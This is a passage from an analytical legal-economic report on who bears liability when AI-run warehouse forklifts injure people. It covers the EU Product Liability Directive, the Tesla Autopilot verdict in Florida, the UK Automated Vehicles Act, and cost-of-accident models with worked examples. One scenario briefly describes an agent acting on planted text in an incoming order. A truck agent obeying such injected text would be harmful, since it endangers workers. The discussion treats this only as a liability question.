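The German scheme does not pay for pain and suffering, so the worker has a reason to sue the builder and the vendor for it. The insurer also has a reason to sue, because it takes over the worker's claim for the costs it has covered, and the Directive expressly allows claims by a party that has acquired an injured person's rights. Both therefore seek compensation from the firms that the law does not protect, even if the warehouse made the worst mistake.

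When an employer with this protection and another firm cause an injury together, German courts reduce what the other firm owes by the share the employer would otherwise have borne. If the warehouse's share were 40%, the builder and vendor would owe 60%. It is doubtful whether courts can keep doing this under Article 13, which does not allow a third party's act to reduce a manufacturer's liability. However, the article leaves national rules on contribution and recourse untouched, and the German rule is arguably one of them.

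A builder or vendor that must pay the full amount will want to recover some of it from the operator. The Directive's right of recourse covers only other firms that are liable under it, which excludes a business that merely used the truck. Recourse against the operator therefore depends on national law, where the employer's protection may also block it. A contract in which the operator promises to reimburse the vendor is more reliable, although a warehouse with bargaining power will refuse to sign it.

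The protection may be open to challenge if the operator has become a manufacturer by modifying the truck. Article 15 bars national law from excluding a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, while recital 11 leaves social security and insurance schemes outside the Directive. The insurer can keep paying, but it is unclear whether the employer can still refuse a claim.

A visiting customer injured by a truck can still sue the builder and vendor under the Directive and the warehouse for negligence.

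### The five changes

The table assumes that the agent came with the truck, that the builder agreed to the vendor's updates, and that the Machinery Regulation applied when the truck was sold.

| Change | Who is liable to the worker | On what ground | What must be proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: speed raised within the range | Builder | It permitted a speed at which the truck could not stop in time | The truck was within the range and could not stop for a person it should have detected |
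| B: slow zone switched off | Builder, if the zone should have been locked; the operator only if the change was a substantial modification | The design let staff remove a protection that people needed | Staff could switch the zone off, contrary to Annex III; against the operator, that the change met the test for a substantial modification |
| C: outside data source connected | Vendor and builder | The agent acted on planted text and nothing on the truck stopped it | The agent or truck was less secure than the public may expect, or breached a safety-relevant security requirement |
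| D: agent's own learning | Builder and vendor | They supplied a product that could learn to pass too close | The truck passed people at an unsafe distance, which its data may show |
| E: remote model update | Vendor and builder | The defect came from software within their control | The new version made the truck unsafe; a better later version is not enough |

Change A can leave the worker with no claim under the Directive. If the permitted range was reasonable for most warehouses and the manager should have seen that the speed was too high for this one, the truck was not defective. The worker then depends on accident insurance or, where the law allows it, a claim against the employer.

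Change B is the most open to dispute. Recital 46 describes foreseeable use as use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Managers predictably switch off slow zones, but a manager who does so without providing an equally good safeguard is probably breaking workplace law, so the builder could argue that it did not have to expect this. The worker can instead rely on the Machinery Regulation, which requires the builder to prevent changes to settings that could lead to a hazardous situation. If the builder breached that requirement, the truck lacked the safety that the law requires, so the court must presume that it was defective.

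In Change C, the supplier whose order contained the planted text will rarely be liable under the Directive, because an order is information, not a product. The vendor cannot defend itself by showing that the operator connected the order system, since customers can be expected to make such connections.

In Change E, the vendor might withdraw the new model the morning after the accident. The court may take a recall or similar safety measure into account, but cannot presume a defect from it alone. Under Article 7, a product is also not defective merely because a better version exists. The vendor can therefore correct the fault without automatically admitting that the product was defective.

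### Losses that the Directive leaves out

Only natural persons can claim compensation under the Directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of data. It sets no upper limit on compensation, and according to Januschewsky it removes the €500 that claimants previously had to bear for damaged property.

The Directive does not cover the defective product itself, property used exclusively for professional purposes, or data used for professional purposes. If the truck knocks over a rack before hitting the worker, the warehouse cannot recover the cost of the rack, the spoiled goods or the truck under the Directive. A phone that the worker uses both at work and at home is covered.

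The Directive also excludes pure financial loss, such as a day without deliveries. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for agents in general. A firm that sells an agent under its own brand is strictly liable if the agent injures someone but not if it loses their money. ActuIA gives the example of JPMorgan, whose customers bear the losses its agent causes.

The warehouse has to rely on its contracts and on national law to recover these losses. An agent that sends trucks to the wrong bays all night could cost the warehouse more than a minor injury would, but the vendor's liability for it may be limited to a year's fees.

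### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive and American alternatives

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a firm's breach of duty caused what the system did. For a business using such a system, the breach could have been a failure to follow the instructions. That could have helped a visitor sue the warehouse in Change B if the AI system was high-risk. It would have helped the temporary worker much less in a country where the employer is protected from being sued.

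The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Some politicians want to revive it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI supply chain. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in October that EU lawmakers were split over AI liability rules. The Product Liability Directive already covers the example one Green member gave in arguing the point, an exploding phone charger that nobody would call innovative. The case for another law is stronger where that Directive does not help, as with financial losses and careless operators.

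California took a narrower approach. Its law AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Unlike the European Directive, it applies to operators as well as manufacturers. But the injured person still has to establish liability under ordinary law, and the defendant can still dispute causation or blame somebody else. California's workers' compensation system generally protects employers from their own workers' claims.

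Two proposals in the US Congress, neither of them law, would go further. The CLAIM Act, from the Democratic representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Transformer, "The strongest AI bills yet", December 2026). If its final text required no proof of a defect, a worker hit by a truck after a planted order would have a simpler case against the model's developer than in Europe.

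### What the liability rules reward

A vendor that keeps control over updates stays liable for longer, but it can also correct a fault in forty warehouses overnight, before the next accident. Giving up that control would not free it from liability for defects that existed at sale, including a capacity to learn dangerous behaviour. The liability rules therefore encourage the vendor to update carefully and to test each new model on the trucks that will use it, because it cannot defend a faulty update by pointing to the original version.

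Good records help the vendor and builder rebut a presumption of defect and prove what the operator did, which they need for any recourse. But the same records can prove the worker's case, and a court can only order a firm to disclose evidence it has. A vendor may therefore keep fewer records where the law does not require them, as with most of the planner's decisions. This is risky, because missing data makes the defect harder to prove, and that difficulty may allow the worker to obtain the presumption.

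Operators with accident insurance have a weaker reason to be careful. A manager who raises the trucks' speed clears the backlog, while the insurer pays for any injury and then tries to recover the money from the builder. The insurer may also recover part of the cost by raising the operator's premiums after an accident. In Germany, it can reclaim its costs from an employer that acted with gross negligence, and workplace inspectors can impose fines. These sanctions threaten a manager who knowingly switches off a mandatory slow zone. They matter much less to one who chooses the highest permitted speed on a crowded night, because that choice will seldom amount to gross negligence. Builders will probably respond by narrowing the permitted speed range, raising prices or asking customers to reimburse them, but only the narrower range directly slows the trucks.

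## Two divisions of responsibility from road vehicles

No court has applied the new Product Liability Directive yet, because its rules are only now taking effect. The nearest evidence of how a court divides blame for a machine partly run by AI comes from cars. The Machinery Regulation excludes road vehicles, which have their own approval rules, but courts and legislators have already had to decide how to divide responsibility for a crash between the firm that supplied the driving system and the user. A Florida jury did this after a crash by assigning percentages of fault, while the British Parliament has tried to settle the division in advance.

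### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot steers within the lane and keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to act at any moment.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on two-lane rural roads like this one. McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. The car kept steering, and about a minute before the crash it displayed a message that cruise control would not brake. McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend,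 Dillon Angulo.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. The parties disagree about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact and showed a visual alert, which could not help the driver, who was looking at the floor. At 62 miles per hour, a car travels about 46 metres in that time but needs about 55 metres to stop, even if the driver brakes hard at once, at 7 metres per second squared.

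Tesla's manual restricted the steering function to highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on this road. The car warned him when he seemed inattentive, and after enough warnings it disabled Autopilot (a "strikeout" in the court papers). A driver could cancel a strikeout by shifting into park and then back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the trip that ended in the crash. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

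McGee's testimony helped both sides. He accepted that watching for stop signs was his job and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. He also said he had expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car.

### The design and warning claims

The Benavides side settled with McGee for an undisclosed sum, so Tesla was the only defendant at trial (Marquette University Law School, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*). In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but let a jury decide whether the design was defective and the warnings inadequate. She reasoned that McGee's admission that he had driven unsafely did not automatically make him solely responsible, and that Autopilot's risks might be hard to find in a manual on the car's touchscreen (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model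 S Crash*).

The plaintiffs argued that the car should also have limited where Autopilot would work, used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and braked automatically for hazards outside the lane. Florida courts ask whether a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks. Either way, they judge the product by the technical knowledge available when the manufacturer made it.

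In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that McGee had overridden the safety features by keeping his foot on the accelerator. These arguments are most convincing on the braking claim. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, adds that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may hit it.

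Tesla's argument is weaker for the restriction on location. The car already limited its speed on roads that were not highways, so it could evidently identify those roads, and Tesla could have used the same information to disable Autopilot on them. A longer lockout after each strikeout would not have needed new technology either.

Tesla's stronger argument is about causation. Drivers dropped their phones long before Autopilot existed, and others have run the stop sign at this junction without it. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have been just as distracted in an ordinary car, but one of them also testified that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. McGee might still have reached for his phone, but someone who has to steer has a strong reason not to look down for long.

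### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, which left 67% for McGee, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, which implies total losses of roughly $130 million. The jury also awarded $200 million against Tesla alone in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim.

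So Tesla owes far more than the victims' total losses, although the jury put twice as much blame on the driver. Without the punitive damages, it would have owed only a third of those losses. Under the European Directive, the manufacturer of a defective car would owe the victims full compensation, however much the driver was also at fault.

Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026 and wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. It wants the court to overturn the finding of liability or at least remove or reduce the punitive damages.

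Tesla argues that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensation it owes, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla also relies on a pre-trial agreement to this effect. Tesla's constitutional argument would limit punitive damages to the amount of the compensation, for a total of about $85 million. Tesla also argues that it should owe no punitive damages, because a Florida appeals court disallowed them in 2025 in *Tesla v. Banner*, on a record that Tesla calls materially identical.

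Several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the verdict or apply the three-to-one limit. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) gives the driver's greater fault as a reason not to punish Tesla. But Tesla's fault was not necessarily minor, since both could have acted badly.

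The Chamber makes the more serious argument that firms offering one safety technology should not have to pay for leaving out others, because if they do, firms will offer fewer. But a longer lockout and a restriction on location are also safety features, and the verdict gives firms a reason to add them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending on its page about the case. The latest entry is from 9 July, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December.

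### A boundary set by statute

The United Kingdom's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* would not have protected McGee. It applies to vehicles that can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring them to intervene immediately, and Autopilot requires the driver to monitor the car and be ready to intervene. For vehicles that qualify, the Act moves responsibility for the driving from the person to a company.

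The government authorises such a vehicle for particular locations and circumstances, such as motorways in dry weather. The authorisation must also specify how the user switches the self-driving feature on and off. Every authorised vehicle must always have an "authorised self-driving entity", a firm with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test. The firm must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. If the vehicle does something that would be a traffic offence for a human driver, the government can suspend the authorisation.

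The person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge", who is not criminally liable for how the vehicle drives itself. The user is still responsible for unpaid tolls, where they leave the vehicle, and using a vehicle that is obviously in a dangerous state. The user loses this immunity if they deliberately interfere with the equipment so that the self-driving feature works outside its authorised locations and circumstances.

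For vehicles with nobody in a position to drive, the Act provides for licensed operators with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. An operator in this sense has a narrower role than the warehouse, because it oversees journeys and need not have configured anything.

The government can demand safety information from both kinds of firm. Withholding or falsifying it is a crime with a maximum sentence of five years. The maximum is fourteen years if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. Senior managers who agree to the withholding also commit the basic offence. A similar duty for driver-assistance systems could have allowed a regulator to learn about drivers like McGee before the crash.

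The user's immunity covers only criminal offences. According to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by the law firm CMS, insurers will pay other road users' civil claims under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The insurer pays the victim first and can then claim against whoever was responsible. Shares of fault may still need to be worked out, but the victim does not have to wait for the result. The 2018 law also lets an insurer recover money from a policyholder who altered the software in a way the policy prohibits.

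The scheme is not fully in operation. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles, which must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Regulations must supply most of the detail. In a guide updated in September 2026, Carrilho expected full implementation to depend on these regulations and gave the government's target as 2027.

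### The handover between system and human

In the Florida case, legal responsibility never passed between McGee and the car, because a driver using Autopilot is responsible throughout. In practice, McGee had left much of the driving to the car, which returned the task to him 1.65 seconds before the impact. Six years later, the jury had to decide what he could reasonably have expected and what Tesla should have done about it.

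The British Act instead regulates the handover. A vehicle that needs its user to take over must issue a "transition demand" that the user can perceive and allow enough time to prepare. It must keep driving safely in the meantime, give another alert when the time runs out, and cope safely if the user still does not respond. The user's immunity lasts until that time runs out, and continues afterwards if the offence results from the vehicle's failure to cope.

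A driver who takes over also keeps the immunity for the consequences of what the vehicle did earlier, as long as they then drive competently. For example, if a car returned control while heading into a bend too fast, the driver would be responsible for how they handled the bend but not for the speed.

This boundary works only if investigators can tell who was driving at each moment. In a prosecution, the user must prove that they were the user-in-charge, and so were not controlling the vehicle. McGee had his foot on the accelerator while the car steered, so even in an authorised vehicle the Act would probably have treated him as an ordinary driver. A jury, by contrast, can divide responsibility for such mixed control between the driver and the manufacturer.

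The jury's method is slow and hard to predict. More than seven years after the crash, the verdict is still under appeal. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. The method also depends on evidence that the supplier may hold. The parties fought over how Tesla handled the data from McGee's car, and in October 2025 the judge sanctioned the company for conduct in the case that she called "willful" and "deliberate", according to Electrek.

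### A named responsible entity for the forklifts

In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) propose that policymakers define a role like the authorised self-driving entity for AI systems that act in the physical world, so that it is clear who is responsible for a robot's operation. They describe the British entities as legally liable in place of the driver, which overstates the Act's effect on civil claims. They acknowledge that the role was easier to create for cars, where regulators had decades of rules to build on, than it would be for home-care robots.

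The same paper criticises Germany's approach, which makes the "keeper" of a highly automated car, roughly its owner, strictly liable for injuries. This leaves out the manufacturer and the firm that updates the software. Under the same rule, the warehouse would be liable for injuries caused by its forklifts even if the vendor had replaced the model overnight.

A forklift run by an AI agent has no driver, so the British rules for vehicles without a user are the closest precedent. One firm would be responsible for how the trucks drive, and the warehouse for noticing and responding to problems. The builder is the natural choice for the driving role because it already vouches for the whole truck and controls the brakes, whereas the agent vendor could replace the AI model but not fix a detector.

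The table assumes that an authorisation lists the permitted speeds, the mandatory slow zones and the permitted connections.

| Change | Who would be responsible for the driving | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A: speed raised within the range | Builder | It has never seen this aisle on a crowded night |
| B: slow zone switched off | Warehouse, if the zone is a condition of the authorisation | The builder left the switch in a menu |
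| C: order system connected | Builder if the connection is on the list, otherwise the warehouse | A permitted connection can still carry an attacker's text |
| D: agent's own learning | Builder | It needs measurements from the site |
| E: remote model update | Builder | It needs the power to block the vendor's update |

The improvement is clearest for Changes D and E. The CE marking covers the trucks at the moment of sale, but a named entity would have to ensure that they stayed safe after they learned something or received a new model. The builder could no longer treat the vendor's update as someone else's responsibility, and would have to insist on testing it first.

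A car's user-in-charge can switch the system on or off, choose a destination and take over. Once the system is driving, the user has little influence on how it drives, so the Act can excuse them almost completely. A warehouse manager changes speeds, maps, connections and instructions every week, and each change can affect how the trucks drive. If the manager had the same immunity, the builder would be responsible for choices it did not make and might not know about.

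The Act's exception for deliberate interference would not solve this. It is aimed at users who make the system work where it should not, and a manager who selects an option from the supplier's own menu is hardly interfering with the equipment. Change B would therefore need a different rule, making the warehouse responsible whenever it leaves the authorised configuration. That would be fair if the builder had locked the zone and the manager had bypassed the lock. It would be less fair if the builder knew from its data that forty warehouses were switching the zone off and did nothing, much as Tesla did little about McGee's 23 strikeouts. A jury could divide responsibility between the builder and the warehouse.

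Authorisation would also be harder than for cars. A government can approve one type of car for all motorways, but it cannot inspect every warehouse each time someone moves a rack. The builder would have to define the permitted range itself, as it already does in its instructions, and an authority could check only whether the range was sensible.

The British handover rules would transfer well. Suppose a truck meets a blocked aisle and asks for help from a supervisor who is watching twenty trucks. The truck should stay safe for as long as nobody answers. The expiring lease on each task, described in *Physical AI*, does much the same thing.

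Written instructions are the hardest to fit into an authorisation because an authority can't list every sentence a shift leader might type. With a top speed or a slow zone, it can set the limit and check afterwards whether the truck complied. If the leader types "take the shortest route, even past the benches", an investigator has to judge whether the leader should have written it, whether the agent should have refused it, and whether the truck should have slowed down regardless. This is much closer to the Florida jury's task than to checking whether a feature was switched on.

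## The incentives compared, with a numerical example

Whether a jury divides responsibility after a crash or a statute does so beforehand, the division affects how many crashes happen, because a firm that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Since the 1960s, economists have studied this effect with simple models in which a firm compares the cost of a precaution with the compensation it expects to avoid paying.

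### Accidents that two firms can prevent

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who began much of this work, proposed in 1970 that accident law should be just and should also minimise the total cost of accidents. That total includes injuries, precautions, the administration of claims and the cost of spreading losses through insurance (Schäfer and Schönenberger, 1998). A firm can therefore spend too much on safety as well as too little.

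Calabresi's "least-cost avoider" is the party that can prevent an accident most cheaply. If a builder can lock a slow zone for €50 and the warehouse would have to post a guard, the builder is the least-cost avoider and the law should make it pay for the accident. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out that this assumes either party could prevent the accident alone. Where two partial precautions work better together, the law has to motivate both parties.

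In Shavell's basic model, a firm spends *x* on care, the probability of an accident *p*(*x*) falls as *x* rises, and an accident causes harm *h*. The best level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Under strict liability the firm pays *h* after every accident it causes, so its expected cost is also *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, and it chooses the best level on its own.

Under a negligence rule, the firm pays only if it took less care than the courts require. If the courts require the best level of care, the firm will provide it, because anything less would make it liable for the whole harm. But to set that level, the courts need to know what care costs and how much harm it prevents. Under the usual test, which the American judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, a firm is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent.

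The two rules give different results when two firms can prevent harm to an outsider. If the firms split the compensation regardless of how careful each was, each gets only part of the benefit of its own care and tends to take too little. Under negligence, a careless firm whose partner was careful pays all the compensation, so both take care. But if an accident happens even though both were careful, the outsider gets no compensation.

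Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, propose a rule that would compensate the outsider in that case. Under "manufacturer residual liability", an operator pays for the accidents its carelessness causes, and the manufacturer pays when the operator and the victim were both careful, whether or not the robot was defective. A court can tell whether an operator ignored a warning, but it can hardly determine how much safer a design the manufacturer should have developed. A manufacturer that pays for the remaining accidents has a reason to work that out itself.

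### One accident, two precautions

Suppose a collision would cost a visitor to the warehouse €1,000,000. The vendor can spend €10,000 a year to test each new model on the trucks that will use it. The operator can spend €8,000 a year to check every week that the slow zones still match the layout. Each firm either takes its precaution or skips it, as in *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort* (1998). The vendor and the truck's builder count as one firm here, and the figures are invented.

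| Who takes precautions | Yearly probability of the accident | Cost of precautions | Expected cost of the accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6% | €0 | €60,000 | €60,000 |
| Vendor only | 3% | €10,000 | €30,000 | €40,000 |
| Operator only | 3.5% | €8,000 | €35,000 | €43,000 |
| Both | 1% | €18,000 | €10,000 | €28,000 |

Both firms should act, because that gives the lowest yearly total, €28,000. It is hard to say which firm is the least-cost avoider, because the operator pays slightly less for each percentage point of risk it removes (€3,200 against €3,333), but the total is lower if only the vendor acts than if only the operator does. If a court picks one firm and ignores the other, the yearly total will be higher than necessary, by €12,000 if it picks the vendor or €15,000 if it picks the operator.

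If the vendor always pays for accidents, the operator skips its checks, because this saves €8,000 and an accident costs it nothing. The vendor still tests, because it expects to spend €40,000 with testing and €60,000 without. If the operator always pays, the vendor skips its tests, and the operator does its checks because it expects to spend €43,000 with them and €60,000 without.

Under Guerra and colleagues' rule, the vendor pays unless the operator skipped its checks, in which case the operator pays. An operator that skips its checks saves €8,000 but can expect to pay €30,000 in compensation if the vendor is careful and €60,000 if it is not, so it does the checks either way. The vendor expects to spend €20,000 if it tests and €35,000 if it doesn't, so it tests. With these numbers, the reverse rule, under which the operator pays unless the vendor skipped its tests, works equally well.

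The firms could also each pay a fixed share of the accident's cost, regardless of how careful they were. Let *s* be the vendor's share. If the operator is careful, testing cuts the expected cost of the accident from €35,000 to €10,000. This saves the vendor *s* × €25,000, which covers the €10,000 cost of testing only if *s* is at least 40%. If the vendor is careful, the operator's checks cut the expected cost from €30,000 to €10,000. This saves the operator (1 − *s*) × €20,000, which covers the €8,000 cost of the checks only if *s* is at most 60%.

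Both firms therefore act if the vendor's share is between 40% and 60%. At one third, the vendor would spend €10,000 to save about €8,300, so only the operator acts and the total is €43,000. At two thirds, only the vendor acts. The Florida jury set Tesla's share at 33% after hearing what Tesla and the driver had done, so the share was not fixed in advance. A firm that expects care to reduce its share has an extra reason to be careful.

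Fixed shares work in this example partly by luck. If testing cost €16,000, the total cost would still be lowest, at €34,000, if both firms acted. But the vendor would act only if it bore at least 64% of the loss, and the operator only if it bore at least 40%, which adds up to 104%. In Shavell's model, where a firm can always take a little more care, no fixed division leads both firms to the best level of care. The rule that makes the vendor pay unless the operator was careless still works at €16,000, because the vendor would expect to spend €26,000 with testing and €35,000 without it.

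### Contracts that move the cost

Firms may be able to correct a bad liability rule by bargaining. If the vendor always pays for damage, the operator's checks would save the vendor €20,000 a year and cost the operator €8,000. The vendor could offer a €12,000 discount to customers that prove they made the checks, and both firms would gain.

Standard contract terms may instead move the cost without leading anyone to take more precautions. If the vendor's terms make the operator reimburse it for every claim, the operator in effect always pays. The vendor then stops testing, and the total rises from €40,000 to €43,000. In theory the operator would demand a lower price or proof of testing, but a warehouse that cannot tell a tested model from an untested one has little bargaining power.

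A cap on liability can matter more. Suppose the operator compensates the visitor and can then recover the money from the vendor, but only up to one year's fees, €60,000. Testing makes the vendor 2.5 percentage points less likely to pay that amount, which is worth €1,500 a year, so the vendor won't spend €10,000 on it. The cap would have to be at least €400,000 to make testing worthwhile for the vendor. In the EU, a visitor who can show that the agent was defective can avoid the cap by suing the vendor directly.

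Firms also hesitate to invest if their partner can change the terms afterwards. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models AI agents that work inside people's accounts on digital platforms. In the model, an agent's users and supplier invest too little in making it work well if the platform can shut it out at any time. A warehouse would have a similar reason to spend less on fitting its slow zones to an agent if the vendor could double the price a month later. Zhang and Xu propose protecting access for agents that meet verifiable standards. The warehouse could ask for something similar, such as a fixed price for as long as it makes the agreed checks.

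### Precautions that nobody can verify

The rule that makes a careless operator pay works only if somebody can find out what the operator did. Let *q* be the probability that the vendor can prove the operator skipped its checks. If the vendor is careful, an operator that skips the checks expects to pay *q* × €30,000. Since the checks cost €8,000, the operator will skip them if *q* is below about 27%.

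Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturers to close this gap by recording more, as with black boxes in cars and decision logs in surgical robots, since manufacturers are better placed than victims to prove an operator's carelessness. A forklift vendor would have the same reason to log every speed setting and disabled zone, but no reason to record that it cut its own tests short. *Acting with AI* (2026) uses the log of a user's exchanges with an agent as the main evidence for dividing fault between the user and the developer. Such a log would contain the shift leader's instruction to take the shortest route, but not what the vendor knew about the model before releasing it.

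The vendor's precautions can be hard to verify too. If investigators discover the vendor's part in only half of the accidents, its 60% share of the harm falls to 30% on average, and it stops testing. Shavell proposes raising damages in proportion, so that a firm that escapes liability half the time pays twice the harm when it is held liable. This is the main economic argument for punitive damages. It justifies charging a firm more than the harm when its part in an accident is easy to miss, but not simply because it behaved badly.

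Doubt about the cause can remove the vendor's motive to prevent harm. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it more probably than not caused the harm. Suppose a new model causes 40% of the collisions in forty warehouses, moved racks and old settings cause the rest, and nobody can tell which collision had which cause. The vendor would never pay. Under proportional liability, it would pay 40% of the harm from each collision, which would restore its motive if the court had the right percentage.

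Some precautions will stay hidden whatever the firms record. According to Guerra and colleagues, liability for the remaining accidents should then fall on the party whose hidden precautions do most to reduce the cost of accidents. For an AI agent this may well be the vendor, because an improvement to a model lasts and reaches every customer. If one €10,000 test makes the trucks safer in forty warehouses, it costs €250 per warehouse, and a 1% share of the liability would be enough to justify it. The vendor can't spread the cost this way for tests it must repeat at every site.

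### An operator that cannot pay

An operator with €100,000 can lose at most that amount in a €1,000,000 accident. If a careless operator is liable, skipping its checks would expose it to an expected loss of €3,000 a year if the vendor is careful and €6,000 if it is not. Both are less than the €8,000 that the checks cost, so the operator skips them. Because the operator is then liable, the vendor owes nothing and skips its tests too. The rule that worked best with a solvent operator now produces the worst total, €60,000. The operator would need about €267,000 for the checks to be worth their cost whether or not the vendor was careful.

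*Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) analyses this problem for products such as cars and guns. If users can pay for the harm they cause and can see how safe a product is, making only the user liable works well, because users then demand safe products. If users cannot pay, Hay and Spier would make the manufacturer cover the shortfall. The vendor in the example would then owe €900,000 after an accident. Testing would save it €27,000 a year, so it would test, but the operator still would not act.

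The manufacturer would add the cost to the price, and careful customers would pay as much as careless ones. If careful customers are also more sensitive to price, they leave the market first, and Hay and Spier find that society can then be better off if only users are liable. Their model assumes that the manufacturer cannot tell its customers apart. A vendor that receives data from the trucks could often do so, and could charge a warehouse more for switching off its slow zones.

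Insolvency matters most where each party owes only its own share, as Tesla did. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors shifted blame from a generative AI system to its user, who usually has less money than the system's supplier. The paper proposes letting the victim claim the full amount from any careless party, much as the European Directive already allows against liable manufacturers. Its results suggest that jurors would not respond by finding an innocent company at fault.

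### What insurers can see

Insurance weakens the motive for care if the insurer cannot see whether the customer is careful. Suppose the operator always pays and buys full cover. An insurer that can inspect the slow zones would charge €35,000 a year if the operator maintains them and €60,000 if it does not. Spending €8,000 on maintenance saves the operator €25,000, so it maintains the zones, as it would without insurance. An insurer that cannot inspect them has to charge the same premium either way, and the operator stops maintaining them. Insurers usually respond by leaving part of each loss with the customer. To make maintenance worthwhile here, that part would have to be at least €320,000, far more than many small warehouses could pay.

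Shavell still sees no reason for governments to restrict liability insurance when the insured firm can pay, because victims receive full compensation either way. If the firm cannot pay, compulsory insurance improves care only when insurers can observe the firm's precautions. When they cannot, insurance can remove what little motive the firm had to take care. Banning it might then lead to more care, although victims would recover less.

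Trucks that record their speeds and zones could make precautions easier to observe than in most businesses. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating insured losses from an agent's observed behaviour, the setting it works in and the customer's exposure. To do this for a forklift fleet, the insurer would need data that the vendor or builder may hold and that an operator with poor habits would not volunteer.

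Some insurers are entering this market while others are leaving. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists several new AI liability policies, including a $50 million policy tied to an audit and one launched for small firms in March 2026. It also lists exclusions, one of which removes AI from cover altogether. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites a report that Berkshire Hathaway and Chubb had won approval to drop AI cover. A large operator without cover has a strong reason to be careful because it bears its own losses, but a small one may be unable to pay.

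### How much the machine runs

A careful operator can still cause more accidents by running its trucks for longer. Shavell argued in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that a firm weighs this risk properly only if it pays for accidents even when it was careful.

Suppose the warehouse is considering a night shift that would earn €12,000 a year before the cost of checks. The checks would cost another €8,000, and even with a careful vendor the shift would add €10,000 in expected harm. If the vendor pays whenever the operator was careful, the operator makes €4,000 from the shift and runs it, even though the shift loses €6,000 once the harm is counted.

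Guerra and colleagues would correct this with a usage fee. If the vendor charges the operator €10,000 for the shift, which is the compensation the vendor expects to pay, the operator will not run the shift. Such a fee is practical because trucks can record their hours and distance. A flat subscription has the opposite effect, because extra shifts are free to the operator. An hourly fee would still be crude, since an hour among temporary workers at the packing benches is more dangerous than an hour in an empty aisle.

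Heavier use also justifies more research. In Guerra and colleagues' model, the expected cost of accidents is (*wz*/*r*)*pL*, where *w* is how much the operator uses the robot, *z* is how much other people expose themselves to it, *r* is the manufacturer's spending on research, *p* is the probability of an accident before research reduces it, and *L* is the loss. The manufacturer should spend until another euro on research reduces expected harm by one euro, which gives *r* = √(*wzpL*). If use quadruples, research spending should therefore double. This ratio depends on the assumption that doubling research spending halves the risk.

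A fee on the operator does not affect how much visitors walk among the trucks. Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on how careful each side was can lead both sides to the best amount of activity.

### The seven schemes side by side

The last row covers both the British Act and the Florida verdict.

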